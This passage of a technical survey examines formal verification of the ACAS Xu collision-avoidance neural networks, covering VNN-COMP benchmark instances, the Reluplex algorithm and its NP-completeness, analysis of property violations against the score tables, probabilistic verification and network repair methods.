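Because the networks were public, other researchers could run their own verifiers on them and compare the results. The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, made such comparisons routine. Each competition instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 ACAS Xu instances. Properties 1 to 4, each checked on all 45 networks, account for 180, and properties 5 to 10 add one each. The definitions in the table above give only 171, because property 2 leaves out nine networks and properties 3 and 4 leave out three each. The competition includes these 15 network-property pairs, following later work by the original authors.

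Six of the 15 added instances therefore test whether N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ avoid COC in situations where COC is probably right. This doesn't matter for a contest between verifiers, since a valid counterexample is a correct answer whether or not it reveals a fault. But it means the number of violated instances doesn't measure how many faults the networks have.

The time limit is 116 seconds per instance. This comes from the competition's limit of six hours per benchmark, not from any aircraft requirement. At 116 seconds each, the 186 instances add up to 24 seconds less than six hours. Reluplex had taken from seconds to days per property, and it did not finish some of them. *VNN-COMP 2023 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) gives the same number of instances and the same time limit, so results from different years are easy to compare.

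A benchmark needs votes from at least half of the teams that enter verifiers to be included in the competition's main track. ACAS Xu was in the main track in 2025 and 2026, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

Since 2021 the competition has used two standard file formats. ONNX, a general format for exchanging neural networks, stores the network as a graph of operations. VNN-LIB stores the property as a list of inequalities. The first output condition of property 3, for instance, is `(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))`. Because networks and properties are stored separately, ten property files and 45 network files cover all 186 instances.

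The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise definition. Ladner and colleagues explain that each team wrote its own program to read the files, and these programs accepted slightly different files. The first version also allowed only one network per property, so a property could not directly compare two networks. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows more than one network per property. The 186 instances are available in both versions. Two new sets based on ACAS Xu, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", have 50 instances each and are available only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

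### Compared with image robustness

Most other work on verifying neural networks concerns local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x if its answer stays the same for every input x′ within a small distance ε:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x)

For a picture of a road sign, this means that slightly changing the brightness of the pixels does not change which sign the network recognizes. Alberti and colleagues say such properties are popular because better ones are hard to write. Nobody can list the inequalities that separate pixel patterns showing a stop sign from all others. But robustness only guarantees that the answer stays the same, so a network that consistently mistakes one sign for another can still be robust.

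The ACAS Xu inputs are physical quantities, so a property can specify the correct advisory for a whole class of encounters, such as every oncoming intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead. A pilot can understand both this description and a counterexample, which is a specific encounter that anyone can draw.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five points on one ACAS Xu network, and at one of them the advisory was stable for ε = 0.025 but not for 0.05. ε applies to the scaled inputs, so a value of 0.025 lets the distance vary by about 1,500 feet either way, each angle by 9 degrees, and the two speeds by 27.5 and 30 feet per second, with no obvious reason for combining those particular ranges.

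The files are also short. The 14 inequalities of property 3 fit on half a page, and a person can check them against the original sentence. By contrast, Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property for small images of handwritten digits that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

The networks' small size also made them attractive as a benchmark. One image network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and about 150,000 inputs instead of five. Even the small colour pictures in another set have 3,072 input values. When a network has few inputs, a verifier can divide a difficult region into smaller boxes and examine each one separately. Halving every input range gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu query, but 2^3072 for one of those small pictures.

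## How Reluplex proves or refutes a property

Each ReLU node has two phases, active for positive inputs and inactive for negative ones. Even a network of this size is hard to verify because its nodes' phases can combine in 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) ways.

Most of these combinations can never occur, because the same five inputs determine all 300 phases. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how fast the number of linear pieces can grow. For six hidden layers of 50 nodes and five inputs, the formula yields 50^30, or about 10^51. That is far fewer than 2^300, but still too many to check one by one.

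### Why a fast general method is unlikely

Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast way to find solutions would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or B or not C".

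The proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the query is whether the sum can equal n. A verifier that always answered such queries quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

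The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in 3-SAT, so the construction has to exclude them. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the part of the original network meant to do this excluded nothing. They replaced it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, that a computer can check a solution quickly. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the solution to check, but without showing that its numbers could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the list of phases instead, which takes one bit per node and leaves only a linear problem to solve.

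The problem stays NP-complete even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with a single hidden layer. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved it in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) for networks with one input and only four nodes per layer, as long as the number of layers is unlimited. So a network with only five inputs isn't necessarily easy to verify. But these results concern the worst case, and a network trained to imitate a smooth score table may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a logic puzzle.

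### Simplex with broken ReLUs

Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and its name combines "ReLU" and "simplex". A linear problem consists of variables with lower and upper bounds, and equations that relate the variables. Simplex starts from values that satisfy all the equations but may violate some bounds, then adjusts the values to fix the violations one at a time.

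Each equation expresses one dependent variable in terms of free ones. Simplex can update a free variable, which means changing its value and recalculating the dependent ones. To change a dependent variable, it first pivots, rearranging an equation so that the variable trades places with a free one. If a dependent variable is out of bounds and no free variable in its equation can move it closer without leaving its own bounds, the problem has no solution.

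Reluplex represents each ReLU node by two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. Simplex treats b and f as unrelated, so their values may temporarily violate f = max(0, b). Once all the bounds hold, Reluplex picks a violated pair and changes either b or f to repair it. This can push other variables out of bounds, so simplex has to run again. If every bound and every ReLU relation holds, the values of the input variables are a counterexample.

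### A network with two ReLU nodes

Katz and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with the network introduced earlier, which computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and therefore outputs its own input. The query asks whether an input x between 0 and 1 can produce an output y between 0.5 and 1. The answer is obviously yes, but Reluplex has to find such an input. The equations are

a₁ = b₁ − x

a₂ = b₂ + x

a₃ = y − f₁ + f₂

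The helper variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ have lower and upper bounds of 0, which forces b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ − f₂. The paper's equation for a₃ has −f₂ instead of +f₂, which would make the network compute the absolute value of x. I have corrected the sign, which changes none of the numbers below.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
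| 1. Raise y to its lower bound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot a₃ with f₁, reset a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Repair the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with b₂, reset a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, only y is out of bounds. Raising it to 0.5 also raises a₃ to 0.5, but a₃ has to be 0. Since a₃ is a dependent variable, Reluplex rearranges its equation to f₁ = y + f₂ − a₃ and sets a₃ back to 0, which makes f₁ = 0.5.

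All the bounds now hold, but the first ReLU relation doesn't, because f₁ is 0.5 and max(0, b₁) is 0. Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5, which pushes a₁ out of bounds. Repairing a₁ changes x to 0.5 and pushes a₂ out of bounds, and repairing a₂ changes b₂ to −0.5. The second ReLU relation still holds, since max(0, −0.5) = 0 = f₂. Reluplex therefore returns SAT with the input x = 0.5.

Reluplex delays deciding whether a node is active or inactive. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes this delay as the key idea of the algorithm.

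### When repairs are not enough

Repairing one ReLU may break another, so repairs can cycle. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair, including pivots made for that purpose, and splits the problem in two when a pair's count reaches five. In one half the node is active and in the other it is inactive. Katz and colleagues chose five because it worked well in their experiments.

For a simple query that needs a split, change the minus sign in the network to a plus, so that it computes the absolute value of x. Then ask whether an input between −1 and 1 can produce an output of at least 1.5. It cannot, but f₁ and f₂ can each be as large as 1 when considered separately, so the bounds alone allow an output of 2. Splitting on the first node settles the matter:

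- If the node is active, x is at least 0. Then b₂ is at most 0, so f₂ = 0 and the output is at most 1.
- If the node is inactive, x is at most 0. Then f₁ = 0, and the output is again at most 1.

Both halves contradict the query, so the answer is UNSAT. Splitting on the first node also fixed the phase of the second, so the second needed no split of its own.

In a larger network, Reluplex gets the same effect by tightening bounds throughout the search. For example, if b = 2p − 3q, with p between 1 and 2 and q between 0 and 0.5, then b is at least 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The node must be active, so Reluplex doesn't need to split on it. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the nodes fixed the phases of all the others.

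Tighter bounds can also reveal a contradiction, where a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Reluplex then identifies which split caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction comes from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once without searching through their alternatives.

In exact arithmetic, Reluplex is sound and complete. Splitting on every node would leave only linear problems, which simplex can always decide, so the search must end. But the program Katz and colleagues tested uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and the proof of soundness doesn't cover rounding errors.

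Reluplex also splits more often than it has to. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, compared it with Planet, another verifier published that year. While a node's phase is unknown, Reluplex only requires f to be at least 0, at least b and at most its upper bound. Planet adds a limit that depends on b:

f ≤ u(b − l) / (u − l)

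Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds of b. In the absolute value example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both nodes, so f₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and f₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Their sum is at most 1, which rules out an output of 1.5 without any split.

### Reluplex against general solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing programs on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Each query tested whether a particular advisory's score could reach a given value, and in every case it could. Four were SMT solvers, which combine a search over true-or-false choices with a method for problems such as linear arithmetic. The fifth program was Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. Each program had four hours per query.

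| Program | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The SMT solvers did not directly support ReLUs, so each node became an "if-then-else" expression that the solver had to split. They also used exact arithmetic, which is much slower. According to its logs, Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting and otherwise ran out of time.

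The researchers' encoding of the ReLUs may have put Gurobi at a disadvantage. They gave each node a yes-or-no variable d for its phase and required f ≤ M · d, where M is one very large number for the whole network. Gurobi first solves an easier version of the problem in which d can be a fraction. If M is a million, d = 0.0001 already lets f reach 100, so the easier version rules out almost nothing. Bunel and colleagues describe an encoding that replaces M with a separate bound for each node. If that bound is 2, the same d limits f to 0.0002.

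The eight queries also tested only how well the programs find solutions, but most of the ten safety properties require proving that no solution exists.

### Results for the ten properties

Reluplex proved the property for 130 of the 171 network-property pairs, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. The depth in the table is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested.

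| Property | Networks | Result | Total time (seconds) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | Holds | 394,517 | 47 |
| 1 | 4 | Timeout | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | Holds | 463 | 55 |
| 2 | 35 | Violated | 82,419 | 44 |
| 3 | 42 | Holds | 28,156 | 22 |
| 4 | 42 | Holds | 12,475 | 21 |
| 5 | 1 | Holds | 19,355 | 46 |
| 6 | 1 | Holds | 180,288 | 50 |
| 7 | 1 | Timeout | – | – |
| 8 | 1 | Violated | 40,102 | 69 |
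| 9 | 1 | Holds | 99,634 | 48 |
| 10 | 1 | Holds | 19,944 | 49 |

The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. Property 1 took more than four and a half days, or about 2.7 hours for each network on which it finished. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 to be acceptable behaviour, but the violation of property 8 was a real disagreement with the score table.

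The size of the input region explains much of the difference in running times. Properties 3 and 4 cover tiny regions, where many nodes can have only one phase, and took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network, respectively. Property 6 covers a much larger region and took 50 hours on a single network. Property 7 covers the network's whole input range, and Reluplex never finished checking it.

Even the slow runs examined only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. The search for property 6 reached a depth of 50, and 50 nodes alone have about 10^15 possible combinations of phases, but Reluplex needed only 548,496 splits. For property 3, it needed an average of 1,240 splits per network.

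### How far the inputs can move

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five arbitrarily chosen points, using five values of ε at each. In the table, "stable" means that Reluplex proved the advisory cannot change, and "changes" means that it found an input with a different advisory. Times are in seconds.

| Point | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
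| 1 | Changes (135) | Changes (239) | Changes (24) | Stable (609) | Stable (57) |
| 2 | Stable (5,880) | Stable (1,167) | Stable (285) | Stable (57) | Stable (5) |
| 3 | Stable (863) | Stable (436) | Stable (99) | Stable (53) | Stable (1) |
| 4 | Changes (2) | Changes (977) | Changes (1,168) | Stable (656) | Stable (7) |
| 5 | Stable (14,560) | Stable (4,344) | Stable (1,331) | Stable (221) | Stable (6) |

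A change of advisory near points 1 and 4 is not necessarily a fault. The network has to switch advisories somewhere, and these points may lie close to a correct border. The test measures the distance to the border but doesn't show whether the border is in the right place.

The proofs took longer as the region grew. At point 5, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the time from six seconds to about four hours. The time needed to find a counterexample did not follow this pattern, because a search can stop at the first one it finds. At point 4, Reluplex needed two seconds for the largest region and almost 20 minutes for a region half as wide.

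Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness, which requires that a small change to any input in the input range has only a small effect on the scores. The query has to cover the whole range, and it has twice as many ReLU nodes because it needs two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. They succeeded only on small networks.

### From 20 hidden nodes to 300

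Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers could handle only small networks, typically with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The ACAS Xu networks each have 300 hidden nodes. For ReLU networks, going from 20 to 300 nodes raises the number of possible phase combinations from about a million to 2^300. The comparison is inexact because some of the earlier work used sigmoid networks, whose smooth activation functions have no separate linear phases.

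Other methods could analyse larger networks than Reluplex but gave weaker guarantees, because they relied on simplifications that Reluplex did not need. One considered only regions so small that every ReLU stayed in the same phase, leaving a single linear problem to solve. Another replaced the infinitely many inputs in a region with a finite set, so its proofs held only if that set represented the region correctly.

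Although verifying such networks is NP-complete, Reluplex could produce useful proofs about networks designed for a real task. But the computation required could rise quickly. Reluplex could prove in minutes that a network never outputs COC for an intruder close ahead, but it could not settle whether one network ever advises a strong turn when τ is 100 seconds.

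## What the property violations mean

Reluplex found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 networks and to property 8 on one, but a counterexample alone doesn't show what has gone wrong. The network may approximate its lookup table poorly, the table itself may violate the property, or the property may be a poor description of what the system should do.

An engineer can look up the same encounter in the score table to see whether the network copied the table badly. If the table also breaks the property, the engineer has to decide whether the table's advisory makes sense. Katz and colleagues could make this comparison because two of them had helped build the networks, but most later researchers couldn't. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) treats the training data as unavailable and compares altered networks with the original network,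 so any errors in the original carry over into the comparison.

Some reported violations are not real. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) checked property 2 on N₃,₃ in two ways. The exact method took almost seven hours and proved that the property holds. A faster method took 15 minutes and reported a violation because it overestimates the set of outputs the network can produce. Running the network on the supposed counterexample exposes such false alarms.

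### Property 2 and the distant intruder

Under Property 2, COC must not have the worst score when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the ownship. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations were "later determined to be acceptable behavior", because a network that is already ordering a turn tends to continue it even when the intruder is far away.

This explains why COC might not be the best advisory, but property 2 fails only where COC is the worst of the five. There is no obvious reason why a network that keeps repeating strong left should rank strong right above COC.

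The COC penalty described earlier may be the missing explanation. It lowers only the COC score, and only after a turn, so it could easily push COC into last place. In the region of property 2, the penalty would apply in about 2% of directions, where the ownship is flying almost straight at the intruder. At 1,145 feet per second, the ownship covers 55,948 feet in 49 seconds, so the intruder is close in time despite the distance, and ranking COC last may be sensible. In that case the table breaks property 2 by design, and the error is in the property.

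This explanation seems incomplete. N₃,₃ satisfies property 2 although its previous advisory was a turn, and the probability bounds below show that N₁,₆ violates it, although the penalty never applies there. The released networks may also have been trained without the penalty.

The number of violations is uncertain. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts 34 violating networks among all 45, while Katz and colleagues found 35 among 36. These counts cannot both be right, and rounding errors in Reluplex are one possible cause of the discrepancy.

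Properties 3 and 4 fail in a different way on the networks that Katz and colleagues left out. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a verifier that examines a network one linear piece at a time. For properties 3 and 4, it identified every violating network from the first piece, but it needed up to 10,000 pieces to identify most of the networks that violate property 2. A violation found in the first piece probably fills much of the region, which suggests that the network learned the behaviour from its table. This fits the earlier explanation that COC is the right advisory in these cases. The evidence is limited, though, because the regions of properties 3 and 4 are so small that a single piece may cover much of them.

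### Properties 7 and 8

The violation of property 8 is a real fault in the network. The property covers cases where the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, the two fly in nearly the same direction, and they are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. The previous advisory was weak left, so N₂,₉ should either advise weak left again or output COC. Reluplex found an input for which it does neither. Katz and colleagues found that this result differed from the lookup table, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown.

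Reluplex never determined whether N₁,₉ satisfies property 7, which bans strong turns, so Katz and colleagues had no counterexample to interpret. A later check, described below, showed that the operational tables satisfy property 7 when the previous advisory was COC. If the training table also satisfied it, any counterexample on N₁,₉ would be an error in copying the table, like the one for property 8.

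### A counterexample as an encounter

A counterexample to a closed-loop property is a whole encounter rather than a single input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) lists one such encounter second by second. Some rows from that list follow, with the angles rounded.

| Second | Distance (ft) | Angle to intruder | Intruder's heading relative to ownship | Advisory |
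|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 39,149 | 43° right | 126° left | COC |
| 56 | 35,437 | 43° right | 126° left | Weak left |
| 75 | 27,032 | 72° right | 98° left | Weak left |
| 105 | 15,811 | 121° right | 53° left | Weak left |
| 120 | 11,118 | 146° right | 30° left | Weak left |

At first the intruder is ahead and to the right, crossing towards the left. The angle to it stays the same while the distance shrinks by 464 feet every second, so the aircraft are on a collision course. The ownship's speed works out to about 112 feet per second and the intruder's to about 389. If neither turned, they would collide at about second 132.

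The network orders a weak left turn at second 56, which leaves 76 seconds to avoid the collision. By second 120 the ownship has turned 96 degrees and is flying in roughly the same direction as the intruder. The intruder is behind it, flying more than three times as fast and closing at about 300 feet per second. If the ownship kept turning at the same rate for another 39 seconds, the aircraft would come within about 700 feet of each other. The left turn has delayed the meeting without creating much distance between their paths.

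None of the ten properties forbids a weak left turn at any point in this encounter, so the network can satisfy every property that applies to it and still handle the encounter badly. The listing also doesn't show whether the network copied its table incorrectly, because the table might contain the same advisory.

### Checking the properties on the operational tables

Boniol and colleagues checked the properties on the operational tables instead of the networks. They encoded each of the five tables, one for each previous advisory, as a binary decision diagram. This is a compressed form that gives the same advisory as the table in every state. To check a property, they searched its input region for a state with a forbidden advisory. If no such state exists, the property is valid for that table.

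They found that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each fail on at least one table, and concluded that several properties proved on the networks do not hold on the tables the networks approximate. They also objected that Katz and colleagues had checked the properties on only some of the networks and had not clearly explained why.

Properties 5 to 10 were each written for a single network, and so for a single previous advisory. The results look different when each property is matched with the table for that advisory.

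| Property | Network | Previous advisory | Result on the matching table | Other tables on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | N₁,₁ | COC | Holds | Weak right, strong right |
| 6 | N₁,₁ | COC | Holds | None |
| 7 | N₁,₉ | COC | Holds | Weak left, weak right |
| 8 | N₂,₉ | Weak left | Holds | Not checked |
| 9 | N₃,₃ | Weak right | Holds | None |
| 10 | N₄,₅ | Strong left | Holds | None |

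All six properties hold where they were meant to apply. Boniol and colleagues limited property 8 to the table for weak left because its wording includes that advisory. But they checked property 9 on all five tables, even though its wording includes weak right.

Katz and colleagues write that under property 7 the network will "never advise a strong turn" when vertical separation is large. The failures on other tables show that this is not a rule for the whole system, because in the operational tables a strong-turn advisory sometimes follows a weak one.

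The search covers only the points on the table's grid, so a property also counts as valid if its region contains no grid points. The regions for properties 3 and 4 span only 300 feet in distance, while the tables have 41 distance values in all. Boniol and colleagues do not report how many grid points each region contains.

### Properties that depend on the scores

The remaining properties, 1 and 2, fail on the tables for COC, strong left and strong right but hold on the other two. Property 1 limits the COC score to 1,500, and property 2 requires that COC not be the worst advisory. The diagrams store only the best advisory, so they show neither the scores nor which advisory is worst.

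Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they got around this. They may have required COC to be the best advisory in the region, which would explain why the two properties, which have the same input region, produced identical results on all five tables. But this requirement is stricter than property 2. A valid result would still establish property 2, because the best advisory cannot also be the worst, but an invalid result would not refute it, because COC could be second best. Neither result would be informative about property 1, because the best advisory can have any score.

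Boniol and colleagues add that every counterexample is also a violation in the original tables. The tables contain scores, so a direct comparison could show whether this is true, but the paper gives neither the scores nor the exact condition they checked.

The limit of 1,500 in property 1 may also be too high to rule out anything but wildly wrong outputs. Julian and colleagues scaled the training scores to have a mean of zero and a range of one. If the released networks follow the same method, the scaling factors given earlier mean that the original scores had a mean of 7.52 and a range of 373.95, so no score in the training table could exceed about 381. The operational tables may use a different scale, so a limit of 1,500 may not mean the same thing there. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing a cost would take about 15 bits, enough for 32,768 different values.

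Little conflict therefore remains between the networks and the tables. Properties 5 to 10 hold on the matching tables, and property 2 had already failed on 35 networks. Only property 1 might hold on the networks but fail on the tables. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks, but the diagrams cannot show whether the tables violate it.

### Different tables, different advisories

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks, the first for each previous advisory, directly with the tables. They counted how often the network and table advisories matched, separately for states where the table's advisory is COC and states where it is a turn.

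| Previous advisory | Agreement on COC states | Agreement on states needing a turn |
|---|---|---|
| COC | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| Weak left | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| Weak right | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| Strong left | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| Strong right | 98.22% | 59.87% |

The networks did much worse where the ownship has to turn. Boniol and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the regions where each advisory applies. COC fills large, uniform parts of the state space, while the turning advisories occupy narrow regions with complicated borders.

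These figures are far below the 90–94% of turning advisories that Julian and colleagues' large network preserved. The small networks may be less accurate, but the two comparisons also use different tables. Boniol and colleagues' five tables have 449 million states in total, while Julian and colleagues' table has 120 million. The five tables also cover ten values of τ, while the networks cover nine. Boniol and colleagues describe their tables as certified and cite the 2020 standard, but the networks were already public in 2017.

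The networks were therefore almost certainly trained on different tables from the operational ones. The disagreement may come partly from copying errors and partly from changes to the logic or the grid, and the percentages do not separate these causes. They do show that the released networks would be a poor substitute for the current tables.

If the networks need a COC penalty added to their outputs and the comparison left it out, that could also lower the agreement. It cannot be the main cause, because agreement on turns is lowest for the network whose previous advisory was COC, where the penalty never applies.

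### How much of a region is unsafe

A verifier returns SAT whether a network violates property 2 at one isolated point or almost everywhere, so a single counterexample doesn't show how common violations are.

Counting violations is one way to estimate how common they are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* found at least 23,547 inputs that violate property 2 on N₂,₇, after rounding the inputs to three decimal places. If the rounding applies to the scaled inputs, the region contains about 200 billion such points, so the violations found are a small fraction of it. The count is only a lower limit, however, so the true share is still largely unknown.

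Probabilistic verification estimates that share directly, with guaranteed limits on both sides. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) sets up the problem for property 2. With Y₀ as the COC score and Y₁ to Y₄ as the other four, let

g(x) = max(Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, Y₄) − Y₀

The lowest score is best, so COC is the worst advisory when g(x) is negative. The printed formula includes COC in the maximum as well, which would make a negative value impossible. The task is to find numbers ℓ and u such that

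ℓ ≤ P(g(x) < 0) ≤ u

when x is drawn at random from the region, with every point equally likely.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use inputs that follow a normal distribution instead, as a model of noise. Their method divides the inputs into boxes and sorts these into safe, unsafe and undecided:

1. It takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on sample points inside it.
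2. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it favours samples whose outputs lie close to the border between the two.
3. It fits a decision tree to these samples, which cuts the box into smaller ones roughly along that border.
4. It computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs for each smaller box. If every possible output is safe, the box is safe. If every one is unsafe, the box is unsafe. Otherwise it stays undecided.

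When the inputs vary independently, the probability of a box is the product of its probabilities in each input. Each input has a 68.3% chance of falling within one standard deviation of its mean, so a box that extends that far in all five inputs has a probability of 0.683⁵, or about 15%. Adding up the probabilities of the unsafe boxes gives the lower limit on the probability of a violation. Including the undecided boxes gives the upper limit.

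Li and colleagues ran their method on nine networks and compared it with ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through a network. The table shows their results converted into probabilities of violating property 2.

| Network | Li and colleagues | ProbStar |
|---|---|---|
| N₁,₆ | 0–1.53% | 0.28–6.63% |
| N₂,₂ | 0.84–7.59% | 1.96–10.75% |
| N₂,₉ | 0.01–4.60% | 0.03–12.04% |
| N₃,₁ | 2.79–7.67% | 3.05–8.61% |
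| N₃,₆ | 1.78–8.50% | 2.08–12.03% |
| N₃,₇ | 0.01–7.64% | 0.23–8.84% |
| N₄,₁ | 0–3.83% | 0.10–8.50% |
| N₄,₇ | 2.07–8.66% | 2.08–12.15% |
| N₅,₃ | 0–2.66% | 0–4.60% |

The new method gives a narrower range than ProbStar for every network, and took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes when run in parallel. A simpler version that always halves a box along its longest side did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. The improvement is all in the upper limits, since ProbStar's lower limit is at least as high for every network. ProbStar therefore identifies more of the unsafe inputs, while the new method proves more of the inputs safe. Both sets of limits are guaranteed, so they can be combined, which puts the probability of a violation for N₃,₁ between 3.05% and 7.67%.

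Li and colleagues describe property 2 as a ban on COC being the best advisory, which is not what Katz and colleagues wrote. Li and colleagues' results fit the original property much better. COC is normally the best advisory for a distant intruder when the previous advisory was also COC, so N₁,₆ should violate the reworded property almost everywhere. Yet its probability of a violation is at most 1.53%.

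These percentages depend on the chosen distribution. They do not measure how often an aircraft would have such an encounter, since few real flights involve an ownship flying at more than 1,145 feet per second and an intruder at less than 60. A violation is also not necessarily dangerous. If ranking COC last is acceptable here, as Katz and colleagues concluded, then a violation probability of 5% means only that the network produces this acceptable ranking 5% of the time.

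## Repairing networks that violate a property

Repair means changing a network so that a property provably holds while its other advisories stay the same. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* writes this as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) such that f(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every input x in the property's region

Here θ stands for the network's weights and constants, and J measures how badly the changed network does its original job. The function f is negative exactly when an output violates the property. For property 2, f is the highest of the four turning scores minus the COC score. The problem is hard because the region contains infinitely many inputs, and changing one weight can affect the output at all of them and at inputs outside the region.

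Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use three measures of success:

- Efficacy is the share of the inputs chosen for repair that the new network gets right.
- Drawdown is the loss of accuracy on unrelated inputs.
- Generalization is the gain in accuracy on similar violations that the repair method never saw.

A repair method that proves the property over the property's whole region doesn't need a generalization test, because no violations are left there. To measure damage outside that region, most ACAS Xu experiments report agreement, the share of states in which the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original. Some also report the average change in the network's scores.

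### Retraining on counterexamples

*SpecRepair* describes a tool of the same name that alternates between searching and training:

1. An optimizer searches the region for the input with the lowest value of f. If that value is negative, the input is a counterexample.
2. Training resumes with a penalty of μ · max(0, −f) for each counterexample. The factor μ starts at 1 and doubles whenever a round of training fails to remove the counterexample.
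3. Once the optimizer finds nothing more, a verifier checks the whole region. If it finds another counterexample, the tool goes back to training.

SpecRepair's developers compared it with three other methods. nRepair, from *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. DL2 adds the property to the training loss but does not verify the result. Minimal modification uses a verifier to search for the smallest change to the weights that repairs the network.

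The 36 repair tasks each had a three-hour limit. Thirty-three concerned property 2, each on a different network. The other three concerned property 7 on N₁,₉, property 8 on N₂,₉, and a combination of five properties on N₂,₉. The last three columns give medians.

| Method | Tasks repaired | Agreement with original | Average score change | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 |
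| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 10,841 |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – | 10,832 |

nRepair was the fastest and repaired the most networks, but it changed the scores by far more than their original range of about 374 points. Errors of this size could distort the weighted average that determines the advisory in flight, even if the network ranks the advisories correctly in each state.

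The methods successfully repaired only violations of property 2. None of them repaired the violation of property 8, the only one that Katz and colleagues had traced to a disagreement with the score table.

Two years later, SpecRepair worked better with an improved connection to the verifier. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* reports that SpecRepair repaired all 34 networks that violated property 2, with a median agreement of 99.6%. This still appears to be the best result for repairing these networks by changing their weights.

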